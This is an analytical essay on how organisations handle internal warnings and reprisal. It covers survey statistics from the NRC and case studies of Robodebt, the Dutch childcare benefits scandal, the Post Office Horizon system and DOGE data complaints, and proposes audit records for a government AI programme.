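The agency's Office of Enforcement, which wrote the study, concluded that fear of reprisal may stop some employees from speaking up. It also said the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive or that the NRC had a chilled work environment. Lochbaum thought the same figures made it "crystal clear" that the workplace was chilled.

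They disagree partly because of a definition. The NRC defines a *chilling effect* as a perception that management suppresses, discourages or punishes concerns, and a *chilled work environment* as one where the effect is not isolated, for example when it reaches several people. Lochbaum is right that the survey results meet this definition. But two frightened people in an agency of 3,000 could also meet it, so the definition can't distinguish a bad agency from an ordinary one.

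His comparison with the nuclear industry is a better argument. The NRC has intervened at power plants where much smaller groups of workers were afraid to speak, without first requiring conclusive proof that reprisal was widespread. By the standard it applies to others, the 64% figure should have led to the same response. The survey is good evidence that fear was common enough to prevent some warnings, but it can't show how often managers punished anyone.

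### One respondent, or nine

The NRC also surveyed the people who had filed differing professional opinions (DPOs). It blacked out the results before releasing the study, arguing that so few people had filed that readers might identify them. Someone gave Lochbaum an unredacted copy of the page.

The percentages for 2013 included 11% and 22%, which are one and two out of nine, so nine people probably answered. In 2016, 100% of respondents said they had suffered a negative consequence, but every figure for that year was either 0% or 100%, so only one person may have answered. Lochbaum acknowledged this, though he added that more than one filer had told him privately that they had answered the same way.

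If only one filer responds and reports a negative consequence, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is 2.5% because, if only one filer in 40 suffered a consequence, a single respondent would still report one 2.5% of the time. If two filers responded and both reported one, the interval would run from 16% to 100%. With nine respondents, it would run from about 3% to 60% if two (22%) reported one, and from about 66% to 100% if all nine did.

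The apparent rise is no more informative, because it could be due to chance. Suppose two of the nine respondents in 2013 reported some harm, and so did the only respondent in 2016. If nothing had changed between the surveys, there would be a 30% chance that the 2016 respondent was one of the three who reported harm.

These intervals assume that respondents are a random sample of filers, which they are not. Someone whose career has suffered may be keen to say so, or too frightened to answer. The Energy Department's contractors had the same difficulty when surveying far larger groups. GAO found that some of their surveys had response rates of about 5%, and contractor officials attributed some of the low rates to worries about anonymity.

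Suppose half of the 2,000 employees at a site are afraid to speak. If 2% of the frightened employees and 8% of the others answer a survey, 20 of the 100 responses will come from frightened people. The contractor would report that 20% of staff are afraid, when the true figure is 50%. The auditors found that many such surveys overstated how open the sites were, whereas the department's independent reviews used sound methods and revealed problems.

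### Measures that should trigger an inquiry

An AI programme with 2,000 employees could use five measures to watch for reprisal and fear of it. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real programme would have to adjust them after its first year.

| Measure | Reading that triggers an inquiry |
|---|---|
| Share of each team of 20 who say they could report a danger safely | 11 or fewer of the 20, when the programme's average is 80% |
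| Response rate to that survey | Below 70% in any department |
| Formal dissents filed across the programme | None in two years |
| Dissenters' jobs, ratings and clearances in the following year | Any dismissal, lower rating, unwanted transfer or suspended clearance |
| Staff who say they have personally suffered reprisal, compared with complaints received | More than ten people in the survey for every complaint |

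The threshold for teams has to distinguish those with bad supervisors from those that score low by chance. Suppose a team of 20 is flagged when 11 or fewer members say they feel safe. If 80% really feel safe, the chance of flagging the team is about 1%, which means about one false alarm per survey of 100 such teams. If only half feel safe, the team will be flagged 75% of the time.

A year without formal dissent would mean little. At the NRC's rate, the programme could expect about two DPOs a year, and it would see none in 14% of years by chance. Two consecutive years without one would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

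So few staff file dissents that statistics can't reliably show whether they face reprisal, so the inspector general should review each dissenter's treatment individually. With only a few dissents a year, this would take little work. The inspector general should begin each review without waiting for a complaint, because the person most likely to need it may have given up on complaining. A poor performance rating after a dissent may well be deserved, and the inspector general should be able to conclude that it was.

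The last measure covers only reprisals that staff experienced themselves, because hundreds of people can hear about one case. If far more staff report reprisals in the survey than to the complaints office, that suggests they don't trust the office, however many cases it handles.

The need to protect anonymity limits how much detail the survey can publish, because a supervisor could guess who gave the one bad answer in a team of five. An outside body should run the survey, keep the individual answers, and combine small teams until each published result covers at least ten people. The inspector general could still see the results for smaller teams.

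A supervisor whose bonus depends on the survey also has reason to tell his team what to answer, much as China's provincial leaders had reason to inflate growth figures. Programmes should therefore use the results to start inquiries and never to determine anyone's pay.

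## Tracing what became of warnings about automated government systems

Surveys can measure how many staff are afraid to speak up, but finding out whether a particular warning changed anything requires tracing it through the files. Official inquiries have done this for several government computer systems that kept harming people after staff objected.

### Six questions

An auditor can ask the same six questions about any past warning:

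1. When did anyone in the organisation first know of the danger?
2. Who first wrote it down?
3. Who received the document?
4. What answer did they give?
5. What happened to the writer?
6. How long did the system run on?

The auditor should rely on dated documents where possible, because after a disaster some people remember warnings they never gave and others forget warnings they received. The auditor should also record whether anyone dealt with the claim itself, since an acknowledgement, a working group or a change of wording may be just a polite answer. The fifth question covers dismissal and quieter changes, such as leaving the writer out of later meetings. For the sixth, the auditor counts the months from the first written warning until the organisation stopped doing what the warning was about, whatever made it stop.

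### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used tax records to claim back welfare payments. The law based a person's benefit on their earnings each fortnight, but the scheme divided their annual income by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The computer spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefit. If she cannot show that this is wrong, she receives a bill.

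The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) traces the idea to a Human Services minute of June 2014, which misread a section of the law as allowing averaging. Human Services' analysis that year found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the same debts calculated by hand.

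Staff at the Department of Social Services objected to the robodebt scheme before it existed. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that his branch would not support the proposal because the law required fortnightly assessment (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The department's lawyers also advised that year that debts raised under the proposal might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 another manager, Andrew Whitecross, strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the scheme.

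In January Human Services received a list of Social Services' objections but, according to SBS, not the legal advice itself. Mark Withnell, the general manager handling the proposal, sent the list to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed from the draft every mention of averaging and of the need to change the law, but the method stayed the same. On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a version which stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

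The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared him of corrupt conduct but found that Withnell had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading Social Services officials.

These warnings were clear, correct and early enough to act on, and they came from the department that knew the law. But the department that wanted the scheme wrote the proposal, so it could deal with an objection by rewording a sentence in the proposal.

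### The compliance officer and the secretary

Human Services ran a pilot in 2015, and about 60% of the people it tried to contact did not respond. This should have worried the department, because under averaging, people who did not respond were given debts. Staff drafted a briefing for the secretary, the department's top official, but in November 2015 Withnell decided not to send it to her. Another manager told the Royal Commission about a fear of delivering bad news.

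In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the individual cases, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She then took her concerns to more senior managers. In January 2017 the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor thought Campbell was being misled and emailed her to say that there had been "a very dramatic change". The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor retired in mid-2017 and that her warnings had not been heeded. Other employees told the inquiry anonymously that they had felt silenced, and some of them left the public service.

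Taylor's warning reached the top, and she does not appear to have lost her job over it, so a law against reprisal would have done little for her. Her difficulty was that nobody had to check her warning, although a few sample cases would have shown whether she was right.

The tax office, which supplied the data, had more power than Taylor. In July 2017 one of its directors, Tyson Fawcett, told Human Services to agree to an urgent meeting or "cease and desist" from using the data, according to The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022). The scheme continued to use the data for more than two years.

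### What the ombudsman heard

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme. Wilson and two colleagues from Social Services met his staff on 16 January. The Royal Commission found that all three knew about the 2014 legal advice and did not mention it.

Social Services then asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for another opinion. The lawyer wrote that officials could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced the lawyer. When the ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, Social Services at first sent only the new opinion.

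By then Human Services had given the ombudsman's office a 2015 document that mentioned changing the law, and his staff asked Social Services to explain. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns, which was false. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving out the 2014 advice and making false statements. It cleared a second official who had attended the meeting, and referred nobody for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

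The ombudsman's office therefore had the original warning before it finished its April 2017 report, but it did not get its own legal opinion. The report included a letter from the head of Social Services saying the scheme was lawful, and ministers and officials quoted the report to defend the scheme. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's view that the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". An inspector general who relied on an AI programme's own testers to interpret their results could make the same mistake.

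### How the scheme ended

Several more warnings in 2017 and 2018 failed to stop the scheme. On 8 March 2017, a tribunal ruled in one person's case that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but kept using averaging in other cases. In August 2018, an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that the scheme was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

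Court cases finally forced the government to get an authoritative opinion from the solicitor-general, one of its most senior lawyers, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November, a date that APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) confirms. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. The scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Several people had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

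The scheme began in July 2015 and ran for 52 months before it was halted, 60 months after Mason's email. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. It continued for another 34 months, about two-thirds of its total duration.

### The Dutch memo that went missing

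The Dutch tax authority's benefits office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a computer model that learned from past applications to give new ones a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The staff could not see why an application had scored highly, which made it hard to object to the score. For part of the time the model was in use, its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch privacy regulator found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and the office stopped using the model that year.

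The best-known internal warning was about people's decisions, not the model. In 2014, in a case called CAF-11, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Parents objected, and on 8 March 2017 the country's highest administrative court ruled against the office in one of their cases. Five days later Sandra Palmen, one of the office's legal advisers, sent its managers a memo that strongly criticised its conduct and recommended compensation.

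Palmen's managers discussed the case at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group on compensation, according to answers given to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. A week later they contacted the finance ministry about a complaint from the childminding agency. But they did not follow her advice. The head of the office apparently wanted to wait for the Dutch ombudsman's investigation before raising the matter with the head of the tax authority. By Palmen's account, her managers stopped involving her in the case.

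In 2019 auditors looked for documents on CAF-11 among about three million files on one of the office's network drives, but they searched only file and folder names and did not find the memo. The tax authority also left it out of its response to a freedom of information request from journalists that year. Officials discussed the case with the responsible junior minister in June 2019, but nobody took minutes, according to the Tweede Kamer's records.

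Parliament received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and all of it on 4 December, according to the government's letter *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021). By then parliament was holding an inquiry into the wider scandal, in which the office had wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents. The inquiry's report came out in December, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The accounting firm PwC later reconstructed the memo's history. The government told the Tweede Kamer that PwC had found no evidence that the ministry's top civil servant or the head of the tax authority received the memo in 2017 or 2019. Members of parliament who studied PwC's report thought it left open how far senior officials and politicians had been involved. The case shows that a document can go missing for more than three years without proof that anyone hid it, and that poor filing can keep it from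 later readers just as concealment would.

Palmen's career recovered, and in December 2024 she joined the government as the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents. She also inherited the problem of missing documents. Lawyers told RTL Nieuws that parents were still not getting their files, and one party demanded a debate with her after another internal memo came to light.

### Horizon and the commercial Post Office

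The British state owns the Post Office, but a board runs it as a business, so it is a useful test of whether commercial managers handle warnings differently. Its accounting system, Horizon, came from a 1990s private-finance deal with the computer company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Computer Weekly describes Horizon as Britain's largest non-military IT project at the time and says the parties ignored warning signs during the negotiations.

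In 1998 an ICL team reviewed the part of the Horizon program that handled branch accounts and reported serious faults in the code. David McDonnell, who co-wrote the report, thought ICL should rewrite part of the code, but its managers chose to keep correcting individual errors. The Post Office began using Horizon across the country and pursued the people who ran the branches when the system showed money missing. About 1,000 of them were convicted between about 2000 and 2013, according to Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*.

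The inquiry's first volume, quoted in Jones's *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (2025), found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction" that the system was accurate. That volume focuses on the victims and their compensation. The rest of the report could not appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. Any account of which executives knew what therefore relies more on testimony than on official findings.

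Commercial management seems to have added obstacles. ICL had a contract to protect, so the people who understood the code had a reason not to alarm their customer. Ministers treated complaints about Horizon as a matter for the Post Office's board, and for years the government did not use the power to step in that state ownership gave it. If a nationalised AI programme bought its models from a company, warnings could similarly fail to get from the supplier to the programme, or from the programme to ministers.

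### The three cases side by side

| Question | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the danger first known? | 2014, from the department's own analysis | 2014, from parents' objections | 1998, from a review of the code |
| Who wrote it down? | David Mason, policy official, November 2014 | Sandra Palmen, legal adviser, March 2017 | McDonnell and a colleague at ICL, 1998 |
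| Who received it? | Managers in both departments | The benefits office's managers | ICL's managers |
| What was the answer? | They removed the word "averaging" from the proposal | A working group, but no compensation | They corrected single errors and did not rewrite the code |
| What happened to the writer? | No known reprisal | Lost her role in the case; later a junior minister | Not clear from the public record |
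| When did it stop? | November 2019 | December 2019, with the first compensation | About 2013, when the prosecutions ended |
| Delay from first written warning | 60 months | 33 months | About 180 months |

The delays are only roughly comparable because they are measured to different kinds of event. The Dutch figure runs to the first payments to the CAF-11 families, because Palmen had asked for compensation. Many other parents waited much longer. The British figure runs to the end of the prosecutions, though branches kept using a later version of Horizon.

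In all three cases the warning reached managers who could have acted on it, but they responded without establishing whether it was right. The Australian ombudsman then made decisions after receiving a false explanation, and the Dutch parliament and the British courts made theirs without documents they needed. The organisations also expected the people they accused, who had the least access to the evidence, to disprove the computer's result. Judges, journalists and campaigners did more than any internal procedure to end the harm.

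Other failures occurred in only one case each. Only Robodebt has produced an official finding that someone intentionally misled a watchdog. Only the Dutch model used nationality, and the Post Office, unusually, could bring criminal prosecutions itself. None of the three cases shows open punishment of the first person to write a warning. In the earlier calculation of an employee's choice, r × C may have been modest, but p, the chance of changing the decision, was close to zero.

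These systems were also easier to check than a frontier AI model. Anyone with a payslip could show that income averaging was wrong, whereas managers of an AI programme could more easily leave a technical question open.

### Warnings that worked

These three cases share the older record's bias towards disasters, so they are weak evidence of how often officials heed warnings. Suppose lawyers object to 200 government proposals over ten years. Ministers drop or correct 190 and go ahead with the other ten unchanged, and one of those ten becomes a scandal. Someone who reads only the inquiry into that scandal will see a correct warning that officials ignored, and won't learn that they heeded 95% of the warnings.

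A fairer audit would start with the warnings. An auditor could draw 50 at random from a department's files, including those that turned out to be mistaken, and ask the six questions about each. The auditor would need a list to draw from, and some of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would help to create one. Under these, departments would attach to each proposal any legal advice about whether it needs a change in the law, and would either finish draft advice within three months or record why they had not. The ombudsman would keep a log of what agencies told his office during an investigation.

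### Government AI and data work today

An auditor who applies the six questions to present-day Western governments gets few answers. The American centre that tests AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Collins (2026) notes in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. Fall's departure is therefore not evidence of dissent.

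In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Their caution suggests people expect reprisal, but neither account mentions a particular warning that an employee wrote and a manager rejected.

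There also seems to be no public record of safety dissent inside the Pentagon's AI offices. The dispute over Claude's reliability in weapons was between the Pentagon and a supplier. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in protest in 2021, but his complaint was that the military was adopting new technology too slowly.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has no publicly known case either. The nearest British example is the Alan Turing Institute, a largely state-funded research charity for AI and data science. In 2025 some of its staff complained to the charities regulator about its leadership and a culture of fear, rather than about the danger of a system.

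The best-documented recent warnings are about data. In 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), sought access to databases across the US government. Two employees who objected made detailed complaints under their own names.

Daniel Berulis worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025 he told Congress and the Office of Special Counsel that a large amount of data appeared to have left the board's systems in March, after DOGE staff got broad access to them. He also alleged that managers had stopped his team from reporting the incident to the government's cybersecurity agency. The board replied that it had investigated and found no breach. Berulis said someone had left a threatening note at his home shortly before he filed his disclosure, and nobody has publicly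 established who left it.

Charles Borges was the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions. In August 2025 he alleged that DOGE staff had copied the personal records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent security checks. According to his complaint, security staff had warned in June that unauthorised access could be catastrophic, and in July a senior official had accepted the risk in writing. The agency said the data were secure. Borges left within days, saying its actions had made his job impossible. In January 2026 the government told a court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an unapproved outside server. That was a different lapse from the one Borges had described, but it made the agency's general assurances less convincing.

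An auditor can answer the first five questions for these two cases, at least from the complainants' side. The sixth is open because the public doesn't know whether or when the agencies ended the practices. Both men took their warnings outside within months, whereas Palmen's memo took more than three years to reach parliament. Neither case concerned the behaviour of an AI model, so they are better evidence about reprisal and secrecy than about technical disputes.

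Much of the AI institutes' work is confidential, so the absence of cases there is hard to interpret, as it is for Chinese laboratories.

### Recording the answers in advance

An AI programme could spare a later auditor much of this work. In the invented case, the inspector general could open a one-page record on 1 March 2027, when the engineer files her objection. The record would give the date someone first noticed the gap between the two failure rates and name everyone who opened the engineer's report. The director would have to respond to the 5% figure on the same page, so if she only promised to set up a working group, readers would see that she had not answered it. A year later, the inspector general would add a review of how the programme had treated the engineer.

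The record should have a permanent number that appears on every later document about the warning, so that an auditor could find it without guessing the file's name. If the programme reworded a safety report after an objection, the record would hold both versions and a note of what had changed in the model itself. An outside watchdog would receive the whole record instead of a summary written by the people under investigation.

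Each year the inspector general could pick ten closed records at random and publish how many of the warnings proved right, how many proved wrong and how long each answer took. The records would include warnings that managers accepted, so the review would also show what the programme does when a warning works.
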